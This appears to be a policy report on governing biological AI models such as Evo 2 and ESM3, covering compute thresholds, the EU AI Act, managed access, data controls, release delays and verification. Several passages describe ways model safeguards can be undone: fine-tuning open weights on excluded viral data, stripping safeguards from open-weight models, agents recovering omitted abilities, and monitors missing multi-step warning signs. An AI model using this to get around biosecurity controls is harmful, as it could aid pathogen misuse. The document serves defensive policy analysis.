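By Epoch AI's count, the companies behind frontier general-purpose models have documented far more safety work than developers of biological AI models. Many of the frontier companies had publicly promised to test for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind, for example, included biological risks in its safety framework. These pledges may not be the only reason for the difference, since large companies also have to think about customers, journalists and regulators. The quality of the work is less certain, because Reed and colleagues found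 much missing from three company reports.

Developers' promises to pause development have not lasted as well as their promises to test models. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

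A serious argument for such a change is that a company that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. But the same argument applies to every company in the race, and it is strongest when competition is close. Companies are therefore most likely to abandon a voluntary pledge to stop when stopping would set them back most. Unlike a private intention, the pledge was at least public, so outsiders could see that the company had changed it and criticise the decision.

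University laboratories compete for priority and citations more than for revenue. Their members' salaries rarely depend on selling a model, so they may find it easier to hold one back. But these laboratories have no large safety teams, and few journalists would notice if a small group dropped its precautions. Most have also promised much less, and the biodesign commitments are too vague to stop a signatory from publishing a risky model.

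## Which laws reach biological AI models

A university laboratory that publishes a biological AI model has usually promised little about safety, and the law requires very little more. Legislators who wanted to regulate powerful AI needed general tests for which models to cover. They mostly settled on two, the amount of computing power (compute) used to train a model and the range of tasks it can do. Both tests suit chatbots reasonably well. Biological AI models usually take too little compute to meet the first, and the second is hard to apply to a model that does many tasks but only within biology.

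### Evo 2 and the compute thresholds

These laws measure compute in operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens:

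6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The rule leaves out some of the work of handling very long sequences, so the true figure may differ somewhat. It would have to be wrong by a factor of more than four to change any of these comparisons:

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences (rescinded) | 10²³ | About 22 times above |
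| EU guidelines, sign that a model is general-purpose | 10²³, if the model also generates language, or images or video from text | About 22 times above, but generates only DNA |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About 4.5 times below |
| US Executive Order 14110, other models (rescinded) | 10²⁶ | About 45 times below |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | About 45 times below |

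Only President Biden's 2023 executive order had a separate threshold for biology. This threshold applied to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" and was a thousand times lower than the general one (Federal Register, 2023). Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until official guidance on such tests existed, they also had to report any tests they had done on whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. A company that filed its reports could still publish the model.

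The order might not have reached Evo 2's main developer anyway. Halstead read the reporting duty as applying to anyone who developed a large enough model, but the text mentions only "Companies". A neighbouring duty, on large computing clusters, covers companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities", so the drafters apparently chose not to include universities and nonprofits in the reporting duty. The wording also left unclear whether the duty covered models trained mainly on protein structures or laboratory measurements, which aren't sequences.

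President Trump rescinded the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in January 2025, a month before the Evo 2 preprint came out. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct.

The three state laws start at 10²⁶ training operations, and no biological AI model with a published compute figure comes close. The largest biological training runs in Epoch AI's database used around 10²⁴ operations and cost in the high millions of dollars. At the same prices, a run of 10²⁶ would cost hundreds of millions, which almost no university could afford. Whether a state law would treat a university or nonprofit like a company therefore makes little practical difference for now, because none is known to have trained a biological model that large.

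Even a threshold of 10²³ operations can exclude the version of a model that people can download. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) gives about 10²⁴ training operations for the largest version of ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale offers only through its servers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same figure for the smallest version, whose weights are public. That attribution is probably wrong. The small version has 1.4 billion parameters, and one pass through the 771 billion tokens the paper mentions would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. The developers would have needed about 154 passes to reach 10²⁴, and about 15 to reach 10²³. The open version is therefore probably below every threshold in the table.

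### Why compute is a poor guide in biology

Compute appeals to legislators because developers can estimate it before training starts and measure it without testing a model for dangerous abilities. It also predicts the abilities of chatbots fairly well, since most of them have similar designs and learn from similar text. The AI Act's introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a general-purpose model can do.

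Biological AI models vary much more in design and learn from very different data. Epoch AI found published compute figures for only a small share of the models it examined, and these ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, a ten-million-fold difference. It concluded that progress in biology depends more on data availability and quality than on compute, and suggested that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

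Smaller models can also outperform larger ones at a particular task. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes a November 2025 benchmarking study in which specialised models were better than general DNA models at predicting gene activity and finding the mutations that change it. Fine-tuning the general models may close that gap, and it takes little compute. Teran also reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, attributes large improvements in its design software to private data and methods. Someone with unusual data could therefore build a model that matters for biosecurity while staying far below any compute threshold.

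A compute threshold can also select the wrong model. Evo 2 is among the largest biological models, but its developers excluded the viruses that cause most concern from its training data. A much smaller model trained on only those viruses would use a tiny fraction of the compute. A compute threshold might still help officials decide which models to look at first, but a model below it isn't necessarily low-risk.

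### Whether a DNA or protein model counts as general-purpose

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for biological models. It puts some duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", and heavier ones on providers whose models present "systemic risk". Only the second group must assess and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons. But the systemic-risk category includes only general-purpose models.

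artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, an online copy of part of the Act, includes the definition from Article 3(63). A general-purpose model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into other systems. Nothing in it mentions human language. Qureshi and colleagues consider the last condition plainly met for ESM3, because other software can use its predictions and designs. The difficulty is with the other two. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, suggest its function and design new sequences, but the Act doesn't say whether many tasks within one field are enough.

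The recitals, the introductory passages that explain the Act's aims, suggest different answers. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, meaning without human labels. Evo 2 and even the smallest ESM3 fit that description. Recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as examples of flexible models and doesn't mention biological sequences.

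The European Commission gave its own interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Paragraph 17 treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Freshfields notes that a draft had put the threshold at 10²². The guidelines emphasise language because, according to paragraph 19, models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output. The guidelines exclude, among others, models trained specifically to model the weather or physical systems.

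Hopkins proposes two ways to bring biological models into scope. One is to read "language" as including the language of proteins or DNA, since the guidelines never say that it has to be human. Developers use this metaphor, and NVIDIA has described Evo 2 in terms of the "language of life". But people don't communicate with each other in amino acids, and communication is one of the Commission's reasons for singling out language. Although Qureshi and colleagues also want ESM3 regulated, they conclude that the guidelines mean human language.

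Hopkins's other route is more plausible. Under paragraph 20, a model that doesn't meet the usual test can "exceptionally" qualify if it is general enough and does a wide range of tasks. She argues that ESM3 stores biological knowledge and can reason across the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and that other models can use its output. The Commission could accept this without stretching the meaning of "language", but it would have to decide that generality within biology is enough. Hopkins would prefer clear guidance to case-by-case decisions, because developers may otherwise assume that the Act doesn't apply to them and never ask whether it does.

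A model that outputs only DNA or protein sequences could therefore be general-purpose under the Act's wording alone, but under the European Commission's guidelines it ordinarily isn't. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them, so a developer has little reason to expect a penalty for following them. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which covers the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026, lists no newer ones on this question.

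### Systemic risk below the compute threshold

A larger successor to Evo 2 could pass 10²⁵ operations in training and still not be subject to the heavier duties. The presumption in Article 51, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, begins with the words "A general-purpose AI model", so it does not cover a model that fails the generality test, however much compute was used to train it.

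The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data and type of output. The copy of the annex at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives "biological sequences" as an example of an input or output. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. That seems right, but it doesn't establish that a model limited to sequences is general-purpose. The annex is about general-purpose models, and the phrase would also fit a chatbot that can read and write DNA.

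Designation is also difficult because the Act compares a candidate's capabilities with those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may be far better than a chatbot at designing proteins and useless at nearly everything else, and the Act doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. The Commission could instead argue that the model would have an equivalent impact on public health or security, but it would need evidence, and the available analysis is limited. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they describe their ratings as subjective and did not test the model.

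The Act's separate category of "high-risk" AI systems doesn't cover biological tools that could be misused for weapons either. According to Halstead, the category depends on the use developers intend for a system, such as hiring or credit scoring, and no developer of a biological tool intends it for weapons.

### What EU coverage would change

If the European Commission accepted Evo 2 as a general-purpose model without systemic risk, its provider would have few obligations. The Commission exempts free and open-source models from most of the documentation duties, though their providers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. That summary might help outsiders see whether a model had learned from dangerous viruses, but nobody would have to consider misuse. If the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk, the exemption would no longer apply,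 and the provider would have to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Academic developers may have a further exemption. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and Hopkins describes the Act's research exemptions as covering models developed only for scientific research. She thinks ESM3's largest version doesn't qualify because it is a commercial product. Evo 2 is harder to classify because a nonprofit led the work and gave the model away, but NVIDIA helped build it, and the Commission counts free downloads as a way of putting a model on the market.

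People who fine-tune a model would rarely have duties under the AI Act. Under the Commission's rule, they become providers only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Evo 2 that would be about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than most biological models use in total. Someone could therefore add the missing viral data to an open model without becoming legally responsible for it, even though fine-tuning is how users are most likely to change its risks. The rule makes sense for small businesses that adapt a chatbot, but it is poorly suited to models whose developers excluded data to reduce risk.

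The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The later deadline would apply to Evo 2, which came out in February 2025.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies. The quickest is for the Commission to read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 itself. They would combine this with new guidelines, which the Commission could issue by itself, that either drop the language requirement or recognise generality within a specialised field. Amending the Act so that a model can present systemic risk without being general-purpose would take much longer but would be more robust, because a narrow model can be dangerous too.

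The EU's export controls on dual-use goods cover some biotechnology but not the weights of biological models. Adding the weights could limit transfers abroad, but it would not address misuse inside the EU. It would also fit poorly with the scientific practice of publishing for the whole world.

### Rules on DNA orders and research funding

Some rules could reduce the risk from biological models without anyone having to decide which models are dangerous. In February 2026, US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741). It would require companies that synthesise DNA to screen orders and check who their customers are, which is now voluntary. The bill places no duty on AI model developers. Teran calls it the first serious bipartisan bill of its kind, but in spring 2026 she found it unclear whether Congress would advance it within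 the next 6 to 18 months.

Screening has an advantage over regulating models because it still works after a developer has published the weights. It applies equally to designs from an altered copy of Evo 2 and designs from a model on a company's server. However, analysts doubt that comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, as the bill envisages, is enough when AI can design unfamiliar ones. Some propose screening for what a sequence does instead. Screening also does not establish whether a particular model is safe to release.

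The July 2026 federal policy on dangerous biological research largely excludes purely computational work, so a federally funded laboratory can train and publish a biological AI model without the review that some pathogen experiments require.

Funders could change this without a new law. They can set conditions before training begins, while a developer can still leave data out or plan a restricted release. The US government already attaches conditions to the use of its own resources. Teran reports that a White House order of November 2025, meant to advance American work on AI and biology, requires "uniform and stringent" processes for giving outside collaborators access to data. Grant conditions could require a risk assessment before any weights go online. But they would not cover privately funded models, and funders would need staff who could tell a serious assessment from a perfunctory one.

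Journals have limited influence over the release of biological AI models because the weights may already be public when a paper reaches reviewers, as they were with Evo 2. A journal could still refuse to publish work that had no risk assessment before release, which would give academics a career reason to do one. At present, though, most journals and many funders encourage release by expecting authors to share their data and tools.

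In 2024, Halstead found that Britain had no legal requirements for biological tools, not even a duty to report them. The government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, supported research on the tools' risks. This research can give developers better tests but doesn't require anyone to use them.

### The proposal for mandatory evaluation

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a law specifically for biological models. Under it, a US federal agency could subject a narrow class of advanced models to independent evaluation before release and impose safety measures if necessary. The rules would cover companies and universities, regardless of who funded the work. The proposal has precedents in medicine, where scientists need formal approval for research on human subjects and companies must meet ethical standards in the trials they use to seek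 drug approval.

A model could enter the class in two ways. It could be trained with very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, on very large quantities of biological sequences or structures. Or it could be trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that few people have, such as new data linking the genetics of viruses to their ability to spread. Officials could update the definition, within limits, as the technology changed.

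The first route would currently cover no models, since Evo 2 is about 45 times below the compute threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues chose a high threshold because they thought that trying to control a vast range of AI research would do more harm than good, and they didn't expect the models of 2024 to pose substantial risks. They also expected compute to keep growing. But if data matter more than compute, as Epoch AI suggests, the second route would matter more, and it depends on a judgement about which data are sensitive. That route probably wouldn't cover Evo 2 either, because the model's training data are public and leave out the viruses of most concern.

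Evaluating a biological model could itself be dangerous. Chatbot tests usually check whether the model will reveal something experts already know, whereas testing a biological model might produce a harmful design that nobody had before. Confirming that the design worked could require an experiment that no one should do. Halstead therefore wants governments to begin with regular reviews of the published literature and to be cautious about asking developers for red teaming. Because of the danger, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest safer substitutes, such as testing whether an automated laboratory can make a harmless microbe. These leave more doubt about what the results mean for dangerous organisms. Literature reviews are safer still, but they usually come after release, when it is too late to withhold the weights.

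Bloomfield and colleagues support both mandatory screening of DNA synthesis and evaluation of models, because a capable attacker might still obtain dangerous material undetected. Some scientists argue that evaluating models is unnecessary if governments control DNA synthesis, because a sequence on a computer can't hurt anyone. Bloomfield and colleagues' concern seems reasonable for a state weapons programme, which wouldn't have to buy from a commercial supplier, though such a programme could also train its own model and avoid evaluation.

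Developers might also move abroad, as Halstead warns, or already be there. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had at least one author in the United States. Of the 20 models that used the most compute, 18 involved an American author. On those figures, a US law would have reached most of the largest models, at least in 2024, but fewer of the small specialised ones. Chinese developers have since become more prominent. Bloomfield and colleagues want countries to harmonise their rules, but think those with the most advanced AI should go ahead even if that makes the rules less uniform. Teran reports that rivalry between the United States and China makes official cooperation on biosecurity difficult, although unofficial talks between their experts continue.

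A legal duty to evaluate models would also need a rule for how to act on the results. Several experts told Teran that the field has produced many tests without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and colleagues want officials to set thresholds in advance, but they don't give a figure at which officials should refuse a release.

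## Limiting access to models and data

Developers can limit what they share and with whom, even without a law on when to refuse a release. They can check users before giving them a model, or hold a new model back while outsiders examine it. Scientists who produce sensitive data can also restrict access to it, which limits the models people can train. Chan and colleagues point out that no binding rules require anyone to verify who uses a biological model, so these controls are either voluntary or only proposed.

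### Managed access

NTI's framework (Carter and Butchello, January 2026) draws on six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop. Under it, the checks on a user depend on the model's risk level and on how much of the model the user would get.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
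| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Carter and Butchello expect fewer models at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels. Their level 3 example is a model for redesigning a virus commonly used in gene therapy, and the model probably wouldn't work for other viruses. Their level 4 example was trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and its developers validated it with new laboratory data.

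The rules are looser for an API because the developer can still monitor how people use the model. Even a simple count of queries could reveal unusual activity. An API also helps scientists who lack the hardware or programming skills to run a model themselves. But monitoring methods are underdeveloped, and a badly designed filter could block useful research.

Suppose a university gene therapy laboratory wants to use a level 3 model that another university developed. Its head first asks for API access. The developer checks her email address and confirms that she belongs to an institution with a legitimate interest in such models. If the developer doesn't know the institution, it looks at the institution's website. She can then start sending queries.

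Later she wants to fine-tune the model on her own measurements, which this API doesn't allow, so she asks for the weights. The developer talks to her by video or checks her passport. It also looks up her publications and asks why she needs the model. If there is a training course on preventing misuse, she has to complete it. She also signs a licence that forbids her to pass the model on. For a level 4 model, the developer would also read her grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the project.

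If a student in her laboratory then gives a friend a copy of the weights, the student breaks the licence, but the developer may never find out. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers of riskier models could instead let people work with the weights on a protected server that prevents downloads.

These checks would keep out anonymous users and leave a record of who has the model, but they wouldn't stop a credentialed researcher who intends harm. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper about which biology questions chatbots should refuse, lists shared credentials and the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles to giving vetted researchers wider access. Carter and Butchello took their checks from companies that sell synthetic DNA, but those companies often go further for high-risk orders, for example by asking for a biosafety officer's signed approval.

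Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reports that RAND researchers concluded access controls might stop individuals with few resources but not states. This seriously limits the value of access controls for biological AI models, because well-resourced groups are also the most able to use such models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes managed access as part of one of four lines of defence. The other three are controls on materials such as synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace who was behind it.

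The case studies suggest that the difficulty of managed access depends largely on who runs it. A US national laboratory has published some of its biodefence tools, plans to share others with vetted partners, and lets outsiders use its most sensitive systems only on site and under supervision. It already had the computers, legal support and staff for this. A small international organisation that wanted to share material from a study of DNA-order screening worried about staff time and legal fees. The small foundation that removes pathogen sequences from its datasets gave its partners accounts and access keys, mainly to protect its contributors' chance to publish first. It had dealt mostly with people it already knew, so it hadn't needed formal checks.

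The most restrictive case involved a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. Federal agencies request a scenario, the group that built the model runs it, and its staff explain the results in briefings. The group found few journals that would publish its findings without open access to the model. It also said it would have struggled to decide on the restrictions without clear instructions from its government sponsor. None of the case studies measured how much misuse the restrictions prevented.

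### Biosecurity Data Levels

Managed access applies after a developer has built a model, but controls on data can apply earlier. In *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from them. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), suggested controls for each level.

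| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of particular concern | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | A login, with a record of use |
| 2 | Concerning traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Concerning traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
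| 4 | How such viruses could become more dangerous than their known forms | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a secure research environment, where they send their code to the data and someone checks the results before releasing them. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, though not to train large AI models. Developers couldn't remove the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, so they could no longer publish those weights.

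Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, whose rules would bind companies as well as government-funded scientists. The scientist leading a project would classify the data before collecting any, and a committee that knows the rules would review this self-assessment by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the more worrying types of experiment, and scientists could appeal. If Congress doesn't act quickly, Bloomfield and colleagues want funding agencies such as NIH to write the first rules.

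The proposed rules would cover only newly created data, because a government can't recall data that is already online. New data can also be very expensive to reproduce. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train, while the protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades to produce. Someone with a model's code but not its data may therefore be unable to build an equivalent model.

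Third parties could still fine-tune a model on public data that its developer left out, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* notes. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model can't acquire a dangerous ability without closely related data. They acknowledge that the levels would need revision if models could learn enough from large amounts of less sensitive data. Righetti and colleagues think a lack of data may be a strong barrier to harmful models, but they consider the question unsettled.

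Jassi Pannu, one of the biosecurity experts who worked on Evo 2, helped write the proposal. She told Axios that, without expert guidance on which data are risky, some developers have to "make their best guess" about what to exclude. Righetti and colleagues also recommend developing the proposal further, but one of them, James Black, helped write it. Axios probably overstated the wider support when it reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed data controls, at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

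Supporters compare the proposal to privacy rules. According to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), they argue in *Science* that researchers already accept limits on access to personal data and still do rigorous work. But under such rules, NIH committees can take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues propose deadlines and appeals partly for this reason. Some of their technical measures also need more work. For example, hidden markers that would help trace leaked data are hard to preserve when someone edits the data.

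The rules could do the most damage early in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic, applies the levels to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Vaccine designers were soon using laboratory data that might have fallen under level 3 or 4, well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the *Science* proposal, an expert panel could lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 the panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exemption for any new human virus would be faster but would also release sensitive data during false alarms.

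### Holding a model back before release

A developer may discover a worrying ability only after training a model. In *The time window before biological AI spreads* (*EMBO Reports*, July 2026), Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings want developers to use the time between this discovery and wide release for outside evaluation and defensive work.

The main precedent cited for delaying wider release comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is good at finding software flaws, and first gave it to about 50 partners. By Anthropic's account, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The delay was useful because they could fix problems before others got the model. In biology, a delay could give time to update the software that screens DNA orders or to test whether diagnostic tools still work.

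A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, to test their cybersecurity abilities. Trump and colleagues think 30 days is a poor guide for biology, where assessing a model's risks may take weeks or months. They would instead end a release delay when the developer meets stated conditions, such as a completed audit or an updated screening system.

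A delay would start only after a test showed that the model could, for example, make a sensitive task easier or get around a safeguard. A model's name or a company's press release wouldn't be enough. A written account would then set out what triggered the delay, what evidence would allow release, who would evaluate the model and who would decide. Trump and colleagues want the evaluators to include public-health agencies, specialists in DNA screening, biosafety professionals, independent auditors and academics, some of them from outside the developer's country. They also want the evaluators to consider what the model might do after training on more data.

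The proposal depends on someone noticing a problem in time. Few developers of biological AI models document any test for misuse, so most would never find a reason to delay release. Trump and colleagues don't say which authority should decide when a model is ready for release, and they want pilot projects before formal rules. A university team that delayed release might lose credit for its work if a rival published first. If a journal allowed it, the team could reduce this risk by publishing its paper during the delay and the model's weights afterwards.

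Companies could abuse the delay to keep out competitors, limit their legal liability or make important decisions in private. Trump and colleagues would therefore require rules on conflicts of interest and public reports on the methods, overall results and reasons for release. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab could become one of the evaluators. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Google DeepMind is looking to provide trusted access to its specialised science models as part of its work with the lab. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The two companies' contributions could create a conflict of interest if the lab evaluated their models.

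### Open science, fairness and cost

Advocates of open access argue that restrictions concentrate power and could slow the discovery of countermeasures. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) presents graded access as a way to keep collaboration broad while limiting the spread of dual-use abilities. Under NTI's framework, models at level 1 would stay fully open, and developers would treat peer review and attempts to reproduce results as legitimate reasons for access to models at other levels. But scientists would have to request access to those models before trying an unexpected idea, unlike the teams that adapted Evo 2 in its first year.

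Controls on data could also make models more open. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if the most sensitive data are hard to get, developers have less reason to worry about publishing weights. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access to US biological data, partly because much of it sits in separate systems that don't work together. Managed access could be an improvement for scientists who can't reach those data now.

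Researchers in poorer countries could lose the most from these limits. Carter and Butchello warn that checks on legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions. They recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person, not just software, to assess applicants. But each exception for an unusual applicant makes it easier for an impostor to get through. An API with few checks reduces this problem for models at level 2, since anyone may use it. Trump and colleagues would base trust on a person's role and competence, and would include scientists in regions likely to suffer most from outbreaks.

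Who runs the service also matters. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government. One said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

Large AI companies can afford to check their users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already check users who want access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). To do the same, a university laboratory would have to pay for servers and legal advice and keep someone available to check applicants, even after the people who built the model had left. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap hosting and to pay for shared platforms where needed.

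Simple restrictions can cost much less. Hugging Face, which already hosts Evo 2, lets developers require users to register and accept a licence before downloading a model. Combined with a check of users' affiliations, this could be enough for level 2. Secure research environments are much more expensive because they need enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared environment, with user fees covering part of its running costs.

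### Release elsewhere

A restricted model may soon have an open equivalent. Righetti and colleagues report that three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3. A restriction may therefore delay access only briefly, and the delay is most useful if others use it to improve their defences.

In *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026), Moritz Hanke, another co-author of the data proposal, argues that limiting sensitive pathogen data to legitimate researchers may be among the most promising options when developers around the world publish open models. Without access to that data, a foreign laboratory couldn't train on it, even if it ignored NTI's framework.

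A country without data controls could still produce its own data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. The United States could make a meaningful start because it produces most of the data that would fall under the system's higher levels, according to PodRocket's *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, which summarises an interview with two of the proposal's authors. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* favours enforcing graded access through controls on computing power. Such controls may suit AI agents that need a lot of computing power, but many biological AI models need too little to be affected.

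### AI agents

General-purpose AI agents could make all these controls less effective. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may help people find substitutes for restricted tools or recover abilities that developers left out. Righetti and colleagues conclude that data exclusion offers less protection by itself as agents get better at programming. They think the current risk from an altered Evo 2 is probably low but worry about more capable models with equally weak safeguards.

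Both groups recommend several layers of protection. Righetti and colleagues want developers of powerful dual-use models to verify their users, since an agent can't alter weights that its user can't obtain. They also want companies that build agents to test whether their agents can make biological models more dangerous. They want governments to protect sensitive new datasets and require screening of DNA orders. The Frontier Model Forum suggests restricting agents' access to riskier biological tools, keeping logs and having people review sensitive work. It notes that monitoring designed for chatbots may miss warning signs spread across many steps and tools.

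Companies can apply such measures only to agents that run on their own servers. RAND's Guerra reports that the open-weight general-purpose models her team tested were about as capable as frontier models, and that users could remove the open-weight models' safeguards. So someone could run both the agent and the biological model on a private machine, where no company could monitor them. Controls on new data would still limit what that person could train the biological model on, and DNA screening could still catch an order based on the model's designs.

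## What verification would require

Developers ask others to believe claims about a model both when they restrict it and when they decide it needs no restriction. Most of what they say is a version of one of four claims, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who holds it | How an outsider could check it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
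| We left certain data out | The full training data, and records showing that the developer used nothing else | The developer, unless it published them | Search the data for the excluded organisms, and compare the training records with the finished model | Whether the model learned similar patterns from related organisms |
| The model lacks a capability | Poor results on tests that would have detected the capability | The developer, or anyone with the weights | Repeat the tests, and add some that the developer has never seen | Abilities that nobody tested, and what the model can do alongside other tools |
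| A safeguard survives modification | Tests of altered copies by skilled people who tried hard to undo the safeguard | Often nobody, because few developers run such tests | Alter a copy on a secure machine and repeat the capability tests | Whether someone with more skill, money or time would succeed |
| Only approved users have access | Access logs, records of identity checks and results of security tests | The developer or the company that hosts the model | Inspect the records, and send in test applicants who should fail the checks | Whether an approved user passed on a copy, and what approved users intend |

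Evo 2's developers, for example, claimed that they had left certain viruses out of the training data and that the model did poorly on viruses that infect humans, but they didn't claim that it would still do poorly after further training.

### Checking what a model learned from

To check a claim of data exclusion, an outsider first has to search the dataset for the excluded organisms. Labels in biological databases are sometimes wrong, so the outsider should search by name and also compare the dataset's sequences with known sequences from those organisms. Anyone with the skills can do this for Evo 2. It is much harder to establish that the developer trained the model only on that dataset, because a dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset and train on a larger one.

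Retraining the model on the published data would be the most direct way to check what it was trained on, but few outsiders could afford this for a model as large as Evo 2. An auditor could instead ask the developer for copies of the model saved during training, rerun a short stretch of training between two of them using the published data, and check whether the result matches the later copy. Someone with only the weights can look for indirect signs, such as suspiciously good predictions for sequences supposedly left out of its training data.

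In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to develop tools for checking what data models were trained on. Such tools could confirm developers' claims that they excluded certain data and find models trained on undisclosed, highly sensitive data.

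Outsiders can use published training data to confirm that a developer excluded certain data, but others can use published weights to change the model until the exclusion matters less. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, judged that the exclusion in the first Evo model had done little to reduce risk, because other scientists altered the model within weeks. Even if that judgment goes too far, a true statement about training data may reveal little about the copies of a model in circulation.

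A developer can publish the training data and keep the weights under managed access. Anyone can then check the claim that certain data were excluded from training, but only approved users can undo the exclusion. This works less well for small models, which others can cheaply train themselves. Releasing the weights but keeping the data private is the worst combination for this claim, because the exclusion is then hard to check and easy to undo.

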